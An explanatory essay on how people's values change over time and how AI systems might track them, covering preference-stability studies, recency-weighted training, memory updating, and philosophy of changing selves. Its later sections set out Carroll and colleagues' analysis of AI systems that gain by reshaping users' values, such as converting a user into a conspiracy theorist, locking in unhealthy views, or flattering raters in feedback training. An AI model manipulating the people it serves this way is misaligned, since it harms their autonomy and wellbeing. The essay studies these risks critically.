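When someone answers a question differently a few months later, they may have changed their mind, or one of the two answers may have been a slip. It takes more than one repeat to tell which happened, but asking many times, at short and long intervals, is often enough, because slips and lasting changes produce different patterns of answers.

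### Answers a day apart and a year apart

Suppose a person has a fixed preference between two options, and each answer strays from it with probability e, independently of the others. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them strays, so

P(disagree) = 2e(1 − e).

If a preference is stable and each answer has an independent chance e of being a slip, then at e = 0.1 two answers disagree 18% of the time, whether they are given an hour or a year apart. The late-night viewer endorsed stopping on 24 of 30 mornings. If the other six answers were slips, e is 0.2, and answers from any two mornings should disagree about 32% of the time. If answers given four weeks apart disagree more often than those from consecutive mornings, independent slips cannot be the whole explanation, and the preference may be drifting.

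The same reasoning gives a rough size for the drift. Let d be the disagreement that slips produce alone, and f the chance that the preference has flipped between the two answers. A slip can hide a change as well as imitate one, so

P(disagree) = d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f = d + f(1 − 2d).

Suppose researchers ask many people the same question repeatedly, and 18% of pairs of answers given a day apart disagree, compared with 34% of pairs given a year apart. If f is the share of people whose preference has changed over the year, then 0.34 = 0.18 + 0.64f, so f is about 25%. Subtracting 18 from 34 would give 16%, which is too low.

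Disagreement can also grow for other reasons. People may remember yesterday's answer, or still be in yesterday's mood, so answers given close together agree too often. Disagreement then rises over the first few days and levels off. A temporary job shifts a person's answers while it lasts, so disagreement rises and later falls. Boredom with the study makes late answers sloppier, so disagreement depends on how late the answers come rather than how far apart they are. A researcher needs answers at many intervals to distinguish these patterns, but five answers to one question provide only ten pairs to compare.

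### Who gets the kidney?

Keswani and colleagues, who want AI systems to follow only "legitimate" changes in moral views, measured how steady those views are over a few days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependents, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were usually about two days apart. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions within two weeks, only 132 of whom completed all five sessions.

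On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This response instability is an estimate of e, so by the formula above, two answers to the same question would disagree 11% to 32% of the time. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when a choice was close by their own standards and when they took many features into account. Slower participants also changed their answers slightly more often, so haste does not seem to be the main cause.

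Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, with 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, but only about 1% on clear ones. For one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average to give an unusual answer and 9.1 to give their usual one.

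A reversed answer is much stronger evidence of change on a clear question than on a close one. Suppose a system knows someone's old preference and thinks there is a 5% chance that it has changed since. Let e be the chance that noise alone reverses an answer. On a clear question where e is 1%, a single reversed answer raises the chance of a change to 84%. On a close question where e is 14%, one reversed answer raises it only to 24%, and a second on another day raises it to 67%. Unfortunately, close questions also reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

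### Do people's rules change too?

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then measured how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient from new pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Drift would produce this pattern, but the effect is weak, since time apart accounts for only a little over 1% of the variation in agreement. The same trend in the repeated answers would have been more direct evidence of drift.

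Fitted models can also disagree when the person has not changed. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who applied the same list of rules every time. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser agreed only about 88% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rules exactly. For real participants, agreement was about 80%, so estimation error could account for more than half of the apparent inconsistency. This error should not grow with the interval, though, so it does not explain the −0.12.

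To see how people differed, Keswani and colleagues divided them at the median on both measures.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout |
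| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Dividing people at the median guarantees that about half count as unsteady, so the group sizes do not show how common unstable values are. However, AI models predicted some groups' choices better than others'. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the last group than for those in the first. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

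Random slips would make predictions worse by about the same amount at any time, while changing preferences should make them worse as the training data get older. In the last group, errors grew over later questions for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the trend for those trained on the second was not quite statistically significant. This fits a real change in how people decided, but it would also happen if they became more careless.

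### Learning or fatigue?

The 196 people in the first two groups simplified their decisions over time. Keswani and colleagues give two possible reasons. Some people may have started with a complicated approach and worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should learn from their later answers. Others may have been tired of comparing patients and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Their earlier, more careful answers would then be the better guide.

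Choices alone could not show which reason was right, even with another hundred made under the same conditions, because both reasons predict the same choices. Someone who has concluded that only years of life matter and someone who has stopped reading the other seven lines would both pick the patient with more years to gain.

The researchers asked the people who finished all five sessions to rate the features and describe their strategy. Those with steady answers tended to rate more features as important than their choices reflected. Perhaps they still cared about features they had stopped reading, which would suggest fatigue. But people may also list considerations because they sound respectable. The researchers collected no ratings in the first session, so nobody can tell whether these people's views had changed.

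A different study design could distinguish fatigue from a change of values. Researchers could retest participants after a month's rest. Those who had neglected some features because they were tired should start using them again, while those who had learned what mattered to them should not. Researchers could also show participants two patients who differ only in a neglected feature, such as the number of dependents. Participants who had merely stopped reading would probably favour the patient with more dependents once the difference was obvious, but those who had decided that dependents were irrelevant would have no reason to favour either patient.

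### How quickly should a system forget?

A system has to record a preference even before it can tell whether a new answer reflects a change of values or noise. Suppose someone chooses A in four sessions and then B in the fifth. If older answers lose half their weight each session, B scores 1 and A scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 0.94, so the system records B. If older answers lose only a tenth of their weight each session, A scores 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 3.10, and the system still records A.

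The table compares these rules with two simpler ones. The third column assumes five answers, each with a 10% chance of being a slip. The last column assumes a real change after four sessions of A, with no slips.

| Rule | Record after A, A, A, A, B | Chance of a wrong record if nothing has changed | Sessions of B needed after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | A | 10% | Never updates |
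| Count all answers equally | A (4 to 1) | 0.9% | 5 |
| Weights fall by a tenth | A (3.10 to 1) | 0.9% | 3 |
| Weights fall by half | B (1 to 0.94) | 10% | 1 |

Halving the weights makes the latest answer outweigh all the earlier ones together, however many there are, so it isn't really a compromise between old and new answers. Reducing the weights by a tenth works much better here. It's as accurate as equal counting when nothing has changed, and it adapts sooner. This advantage grows as the record gets longer. After 30 sessions of A, changing the result would take 31 sessions of B with equal counting, but only seven with the one-tenth reduction.

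Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use recency weighting to train language models. They adapt direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Their version multiplies each comparison's contribution by

γ^age,

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 14 time steps ago counts about half as much as a new one. Ordinary training corresponds to γ = 1. If preferences have changed, the old and new comparisons contradict each other, and ordinary training treats the contradictions as labelling errors.

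The researchers compared recency weighting with ordinary training on data covering 100 time steps. In some tests, the preferences switched suddenly from those of one automated scorer to those of another. When most of the labels reversed and the switch came late, recency weighting was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. In another test, answers to opinion questions moved gradually from typical American responses to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Recency weighting predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for ordinary training. Giving the model the date of each comparison made little difference. Where preferences stayed the same, recency weighting did no harm.

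These results are useful for preferences that really have changed, but all the changes were simulated and permanent. Nobody in the data changed their views temporarily, which is the case where recency weighting does worst. The theory behind the method also sets γ according to how far preferences have moved in total, and it assumes the designer knows this, when in practice the designer is trying to find it out. Repeating some questions at different intervals would at least give an estimate.

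Any rule that updates gradually also lags behind the user's values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model an assistant whose estimate of its user's values moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the current values at each step. If that fraction is a tenth and the values drift steadily, the estimate is always ten steps out of date.

In the model, the assistant also pulls the user's values towards its outdated picture of them, while changing circumstances pull them towards values that suit those circumstances. With the paper's default settings, and leaving out the influence of other people, the user's values lag 20 steps behind circumstances without the assistant's pull and 40 steps with it. An assistant could therefore slow the change it was meant to detect. This result comes from a mathematical model rather than from studying real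 users, and the model treats the values that fit the circumstances as the best ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

A system can also model learning explicitly, giving later answers more weight because the person has more experience, not simply because the answers are newer. It predicts that answers will change less as the person finds out what they like. If the late-night viewer tries putting the phone away at midnight, their answers in the first week may mostly reflect how strange it feels. By the fourth week they know more about what early nights are like. But if they are bored with the questions by then, the system could mistake short, uniform answers for a settled view.

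### Asking what changed

The most direct method is to ask the person to explain and confirm the change. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) used simulated users to compare ways for a personal assistant to update its memory. Some users changed a preference, while others were sarcastic, made typing errors or gave only weak hints. A memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of the real changes but also accepted 41.2% of the false ones. A trained system that could ask when it was unsure followed 83.5% of the real changes and accepted 8.9% of the false ones.

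The training seems to have mattered more than the design details. Another trained model, which also had the option of asking, scored 82.1% and 12.4%. Both models learned from examples labeled as real or false changes, and a designer working with real users would seldom have such labels.

The system also loses confidence in different kinds of preferences at different speeds. Without new confirmation, its confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable value, a week for a preference tied to a particular context, and less than a day and a half for a passing goal. Hossain and colleagues chose these three speeds by testing a range of values on separate data, then kept them fixed. When they let the system learn the speeds along with everything else, the speeds became almost identical and the system tracked fewer real changes. The system can also narrow a preference instead of replacing it. If a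 user asks for short answers during a meeting, for example, it can record that the user wants brevity in meetings and detail elsewhere.

They also work out when a question is worth asking. It is worthwhile if

cost of asking + chance of a misleading reply < chance that the best guess is wrong.

When a single answer on a close question was reversed, the best guess was that nothing had changed, but there was a 24% chance that this was wrong. If replies are misleading 5% of the time, asking the person lowers the chance of error from 24% to 5%. The system should therefore ask as long as the interruption is less than 19% as bad as a wrong record. Hossain and colleagues limited their system to about one question in every twelve interactions to avoid pestering people.

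Inferring a new preference from events in someone's life is harder. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on simulated conversations lasting six months. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks, but mentions only the new job. When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. The best model answered 52.8% of the five-option questions correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points in two of the newest models.

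The models do seem too attached to earlier statements, but the simulation decides what the user now prefers, and plenty of real chief executives may still enjoy a Socratic discussion. Li and colleagues also collected data from 160 people, who rated 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks. The participants described experiences they had planned and, before and after each one, rated six preferences it might affect. For 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. So most experiences did not have such a large effect, and some of the changes were probably noise. Comparing them with changes in ratings over fortnights without a planned experience would show how many. The data are public, so other researchers could also check whether ratings twelve weeks apart differ more than ratings two weeks apart.

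A question about change can be leading, as in "Have you gone off long videos?" It would be better to show the late-night viewer that they regretted watching on four mornings in five last spring but only one in five this month, and ask what they make of it. The viewer might explain that the early shifts have ended, that they answered carelessly, or that they now care more about having time to themselves. People can construct an explanation on the spot, so the assistant should check again some weeks later.

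### Change over lifetimes and generations

None of these experiments lasted long enough to observe the changes that come with age. Kanwal and Tran summarise evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, which makes novelty and social approval more important to them. Older people tend to prioritise emotional stability and close relationships more. Studies that follow the same people through adulthood also find that personality traits shift towards greater self-control. These are average tendencies, so a system should not assume that a particular user's preferences will change in the same way.

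Values also differ between generations. According to Kanwal and Tran, large international surveys link these differences to economic security and the stability of institutions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones.

If Inglehart is right, a society can change its values without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of an older generation and 70% of a younger one support some policy. As the younger generation grows from none to half of the population, support rises from 30% to 50%, even if everyone keeps the same opinion for life. A company that trains a model on everyone's recent answers would detect a real change in the public, but it would be wrong to apply that change to a 70-year-old who has held the same view since 1980.

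A survey taken in a single year cannot show whether older people differ from younger people because of their age or because of when they were born. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can show whether individuals change. Researchers still have to allow for noise, since some people who give a different answer after ten years would have given a different answer the next day. A panel also cannot fully separate the effects of ageing from those of events that affect everybody, because its members all get older as those events happen.

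### Learning moral change from old texts

For changes that took centuries, researchers have only what people left behind. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, try to model them with texts from the 13th to the 21st century. They trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 further on each century's texts, which produced 18 historical models to stand in for people of the time. To compare the models' values, they asked each one 5,104 questions and summarised the answers as scores on 19 dimensions. The project sets three challenges for alignment methods:

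- **Follow.** The AI receives preferences from one century after another and has to keep up with them.
- **Predict.** It receives the same information but has to come close to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The AI's outputs also become training data for the historical models, so it can influence the values it learns from. Qiu and colleagues then compare the resulting values with those of later centuries.

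Qiu and colleagues tested methods that realigned the AI to each new century and others that extended past trends into the future. Extending the trends brought no consistent benefit, and a method that only realigned the AI scored highest on the prediction challenge. They call their results exploratory, and the challenges need better data before anyone can say whether moral change is predictable.

The models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. They all started from a modern language model, so some modern attitudes probably remain in the medieval ones. The texts are almost entirely in English, and about two-thirds of them by length come from a database of legal documents. The sources also cover different periods, so an apparent change in values could partly be a change in the kinds of writing the collection contains. For example, religious content peaks in the 16th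 century and falls sharply after the 17th. This matches the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but it measures what people wrote and preserved, which may differ from what most people cared about.

The challenges also measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. This measure gives sensible results for the abolition of slavery, but an AI that learned to anticipate later values would anticipate a moral decline just as readily.

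More recent work with historical language models faces some of the same problems. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as a particular kind of person from the past would, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. It warns that a model of old texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

People's impressions of the past are unreliable too. They tend to believe earlier generations were more moral, although survey evidence suggests this is probably untrue. In an experiment with 240 people, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) found that talking to a model trained on text from before 1930 weakened this belief, compared with talking to a modern model. The conversations may have corrected a mistaken impression, but a change in what people believe about the past is not evidence of what the past was like. Answers people gave at the time to questions researchers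 still ask are much better evidence, though for most questions they go back only a few decades.

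## When a person's values change, which version should count?

Even with good evidence that someone's values have really changed, a system still has to decide how to respond. Usually it should follow the new values, just as a friend would stop offering coffee to someone who no longer likes it. But people sometimes fear what they will come to want, and sometimes the system itself helps cause the change. Philosophers have discussed changing values since at least the 1970s, and AI researchers have more recently begun to consider how AI influences those changes.

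### A promise against one's later self

The best-known case, which *Parfit and the Russians* quotes, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist" (reproduced in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016). Years later he has lost them and asks her to revoke the document. She thinks the man she promised no longer exists, so nobody can release her from the promise.

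In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argued that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak, we may regard the later self as a different person, who is less bound by past commitments. This supports the wife's view that her husband cannot release her, but it also undermines the original gift, because if the older man is a different person, the younger one gave away land that wasn't his.

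The wife's position may also seem stronger than it is because many readers admire the young man's ideals. Suppose a young miser feared becoming generous and made his wife promise to block any gifts he later tried to make. The two cases have the same structure, but few people would want her to keep that promise once he had become generous. In the Russian's case, we may sympathize with the young man's values because they are better, not because they came first.

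Giving equal weight to every period of a person's life does not settle which version of their values should count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but now cares only about physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If past desires counted as much as present ones, her years of wanting to be a musician might mean that she should join the band. Parfit thinks it implausible that people should try to fulfil desires they no longer have and will never have again.

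Future desires seem to deserve more weight, at least when they concern enjoyment. Pettigrew's Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is 90. He would love it today but probably won't at 90, which is a good reason to keep the money. The LessWrong post *Book review* describes the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's view that people should care as much about their distant future selves as their present ones. Even if Erik accepts this, he still needs to know whether his present or later values decide what is good for him at 90. His later tastes seem a sensible guide when the choice is about rollercoasters, but it is less obvious that the Russian should defer to his later tastes about justice.

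### Choices that change the chooser

The problem is harder when a choice determines which values the person will have. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and will prefer being married if they stay single. Whatever they do, they will wish they had done the other thing. Bykvist argues that how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they should do. One should ask how good each life would seem to the person living it. With some invented scores, the rule works like this:

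| | Score for marriage | Score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| After marrying | **4** | 6 |
| After staying single | 7 | **5** |

The rule compares the two scores in bold and recommends staying single. It sensibly ignores the 7, which comes from someone who only imagines being married. But it assumes that the married person's 4 and the single person's 5 are on the same scale. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist adds that preferences that change with the choice provide no stable standard of what is good for the person.

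The rule also trusts people's later evaluations. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this trust when somebody has improperly influenced those evaluations. For example, someone persuaded by a cult to love cult life might give it a 9.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know what some experiences, such as having a child, will be like until they have them, and that these experiences may also change what they care about. If so, a prospective parent cannot give parenthood a score. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul concludes that such choices have no rational basis, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit reached a similar conclusion about "big decisions" in 2006.

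That conclusion seems too strong. A prospective parent can learn a lot from other people, as Pettigrew did by watching friends come to value time with their children above time with him. He can use this to predict roughly how his own values might change, but not to settle whether he should choose by his current values or the ones he would acquire.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group and average their values. With three selves, the rule is

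value of an outcome = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃,

where each U is the score that one self gives the outcome, and the weights w add up to one. If the outcome is uncertain, the person averages again over the possibilities, using only their current beliefs about how likely each one is. Pettigrew treats beliefs differently because a person's current beliefs should already take account of the evidence their past selves had. In a group, nobody can complain if the person deciding uses the best available estimate of the facts, but they can complain if that person consults only their own values.

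He illustrates the rule with his own decision about whether to adopt a child, here called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. In his example, he comes to want whichever temperament he thinks she probably has. Suppose Sophie is an introvert, but after five years he wrongly thinks she is probably an extrovert, and after ten years he thinks she is probably an introvert after all. The scores for this course of events are:

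| | Now | In five years | In ten years | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 2 | −10 | 6 | −0.67 | 2.4 |
| Do not adopt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, adopting is the worse option because of one bad period. With the second set of weights, which I chose to show the contrast, adopting is better by a wide margin. The result depends on the weights, which the rule does not supply. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests that the current self can perhaps give its own values a bit more weight but must consider those of future selves. Past selves may also deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that put the current self where it is.

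The selves' scores are also hard to compare. If the self in five years tends to exaggerate, and its −10 is equivalent to −4 on the other selves' scale, equal weights give adopting a score of 1.33, making it the better option. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether different selves' scores are comparable.

He also worries that the recommendation depends on how finely he describes the outcomes. If "becoming Sophie's parent" is a single outcome, all his selves give it a 2, and the recommendation is to adopt. If he distinguishes the eight combinations of Sophie's temperament and his later views, he calculates an average of 0 for adopting, and the recommendation is not to adopt. But the probabilities in that calculation are inconsistent with the rest of the example, because they include a one-in-six chance that Sophie is an introvert while he is certain she is an extrovert. With probabilities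 that match his beliefs, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions.

The worry is still justified in other cases. Suppose a child can have one of two temperaments, and parents come to prefer the one their child has before they can tell which it is. They score that temperament at 6 and the other at −2. Since they think the two are equally likely, they would score parenthood in general at 2, even though their child always has the temperament they score at 6. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about, which here means using the 6.

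Carroll and colleagues raise two further objections. First, if people reassess the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights may lead them to make plans and then abandon them. This matters most for an assistant that helps with a long project. Second, it is unclear how to separate the weights from the scores, because someone's present values may already include a view about how much their future wishes matter. This creates a risk of counting the same concern twice.

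A person whose values keep changing can also lose money. Someone who sells a guitar cheaply after losing interest in music, then buys it back at a higher price when the interest returns, is worse off even though each trade made sense at the time. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way does not make a person irrational. That seems right, but a company that could predict or cause the changes could easily make money from them.

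### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes try to overrule their later preferences instead of averaging them with their current ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Obeying her would make the first instruction useless, but refusing would overrule an adult's decision about what to eat.

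Economists have long studied this kind of commitment. In 1955, Robert Strotz wrote that people who expect to abandon their plans can either bind themselves to them or make only plans they will carry out. Thomas Schelling later discussed how people recruit others to enforce the rules they set for themselves. The app users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used software in a similar way, to limit their own time on apps.

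Alice's second request could come from a craving or from a lasting change in what she values. A delay would help distinguish the two. The assistant could agree to drop the rule if she still wanted to the next morning, which would stop most late-night orders but still let her change the rule after reflection. The late-night viewer could set a midnight limit that they can change only in the afternoon. People who want stricter limits could choose a longer delay, with an exception for emergencies.

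Pettigrew's Fernando can sign up now to have 10% of his pension payments go to effective charities after he retires. He cannot reverse the decision, and he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. A delay would not help him, because the conflict doesn't come from a craving. His retired self will have a settled view, and will be the one with less money. The charities would benefit whichever self is right, and that may justify the gift, but it is a moral reason, not a reason to think his younger self has more authority.

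AI could make such commitments much more effective. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided its user cannot switch it off. That condition is a good reason to be wary, because an assistant that nobody can override will enforce a mistake for as long as it runs. A wife who has made a promise can still break it if she sees that circumstances have changed.

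### When the AI changes the person

The philosophers mostly consider people who make their own choices, whereas Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should do when its actions can change the values it is meant to serve. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the world is in some state and the AI takes an action, which determines how likely each next state is. A reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon.

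Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state". It includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Every action can change both the world and the person:

(state, θ) and action → (new state, new θ).

Each version of a person's values, θ, has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can receive different scores. A policy that is best under one θ may be terrible under another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every θ that the AI's actions could lead to. An engineer could treat θ as one more part of the state, but would still have to decide which θ to use to score each step.

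### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural outlook. Bob starts with his natural outlook and strongly dislikes the idea of being converted. His scores for each step are:

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
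| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, the natural Bob gives a total of 30 to doing nothing throughout and −300 to constant conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −300 to doing nothing and 300 to the conspiracy theories, and no policy is best for both Bobs.

A recommender system that learns from clicks in effect adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, an objective Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. In his natural state, Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, but once converted he scores each later one at 100.

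| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over a horizon of H steps, conspiracy theories yield a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing yields 10H. The first is larger once H exceeds about 2.2, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead maximizes its reward by converting Bob. This holds even if the system has no malice or interest in conspiracy theories, because its objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that changing the person is part of the best strategy.

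Even a slight gain in reward makes converting Bob worthwhile if the horizon is long enough. If the converted Bob scored each conspiracy theory at only 12, the horizon would need to be at least 57 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two outlooks, no chance events and no way back to the first outlook. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the influence is always worthwhile over a sufficiently long horizon.

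An engineer might therefore shorten the planning horizon. A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would favour clickbait, which wins a click now and makes users distrust its recommendations later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could let a system learn how to make people addicted. It is also not obvious how far ahead a system plans. A system that chooses only the next video can still end up with a long-term strategy if its engineers keep retraining it to predict the length of whole sessions.

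Blaming the scores instead of real-time reward doesn't solve the problem. If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would presumably give it −1,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever.

A stronger objection to real-time reward is that it can recommend something that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over three steps, influencing the person twice and then doing nothing gives a total reward of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. Someone who cared only about how happy people feel might accept this result, since the changed person gives everything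 higher scores, but it is still an odd way to serve a person who never wants to be influenced.

### Locking in the starting point

Scoring everything by the values Bob had at the beginning means the AI gains nothing by changing how he scores things. This works if Bob starts with his natural outlook. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the best policy by that score is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to win him back if he loses interest by chance.

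Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They adapt the term from discussions of how advanced AI might fix a whole society's values in place, and apply it to one person. A more realistic example is a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns even when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Collecting new data now and then may not help, because a person whose values are locked in will express the same preferences again.

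An AI that acts on someone's initial values can also push them away from those values. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although writing poetry would not make him happy. The AI should encourage him, according to his initial values. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps urging him on because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

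### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when a person's values change. The table gives the best policy under each objective for two people, Bob and Derek. Bob starts with his natural outlook and is in a process that lasts at least three steps. Derek starts out wanting to be a poet.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Bob | Derek | What it gets wrong |
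|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation succeeds if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Locks in old values and can make the later person miserable |
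| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives no credit for helping values improve beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the AI must not alter how their values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence along with bad |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Encourages clickbait and makes the system less capable |
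| Privileged | Those of one version that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Requires the designer to know which version is right |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Those of every version the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Existing methods resemble several of these. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when any flattery in it has already influenced them. One can also see it as myopic, since training usually considers only the next response. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged objective, but the version of the person it privileges does not exist yet. These comparisons are loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Real training data mix the views of many people at many times, so the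 result may not match any of the eight.

### Changes that every version accepts

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, comes closest to allowing good influence while forbidding bad. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

expected total by R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total by R_θ if the AI does nothing

for every θ that the AI could bring about. From the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that is Pareto-efficient, which means that no other passing policy would be better by one version's values without being worse by another's. Since each version compares the policy only with inaction, nobody has to put different versions' scores on a common scale. This avoids a major difficulty with Pettigrew's average.

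The objective works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer whichever career they had taken up, so no single policy is best. But every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing, because the natural Bob rates each step of conspiracy theories 110 points below inaction and so vetoes it. The more the versions disagree, the less the AI may do, and an AI that could lead a person to many different outlooks will have difficulty satisfying them all. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all.

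The veto also extends to versions of a person that will never exist. Suppose the AI could offer Bob a course on checking sources, which he would like both before and after taking it. If the AI could also have turned him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate the course, that imaginary Bob can block it. Bykvist's principle that the views of someone who never led a life are irrelevant would remove this veto. But ignoring versions that never exist is risky, because the AI could then influence which versions come to exist and so which ones get a veto.

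Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the AI uses acceptable means. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can get him to drink two by making him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. This passes the test, even though many people would rather be reminded to drink than be made more anxious.

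The test also has to define what counts as doing nothing. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a video feed has no neutral option. Researchers have compared recommender systems with reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. The late-night viewer might be better off with a given feed than with random videos but worse off than with no feed, so the choice of comparison could decide what the AI is allowed to do.

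### Could a better objective solve the problem?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. But failures in a few invented examples do not prove that a different objective would also fail. They also used their own judgement to decide what counts as a failure, and they invite readers to disagree.

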